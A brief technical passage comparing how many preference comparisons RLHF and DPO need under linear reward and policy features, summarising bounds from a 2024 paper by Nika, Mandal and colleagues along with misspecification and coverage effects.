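A direct method may also need more labels. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies linear rewards with $d_R$ features and policies with $d_P$ features. Apart from a loss that the penalty adds to both methods, RLHF's loss shrinks like $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ with $n$ comparisons, and DPO's like $d_P/(\tau n)$. Setting $\tau$ to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ makes DPO's rate $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. A task with 10 reward features and 1,000 policy features would then take about 100 times as many comparisons with DPO as with RLHF, if the constants are similar. When the true reward isn't linear in the features, DPO can do better,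 because RLHF has an extra error that more data doesn't remove. Both bounds also get worse when the comparisons cover the relevant features poorly. Nika and colleagues note that pessimism addresses this in the methods of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhan and colleagues, but that the problem remains in DPO and in ordinary RLHF with a penalty.
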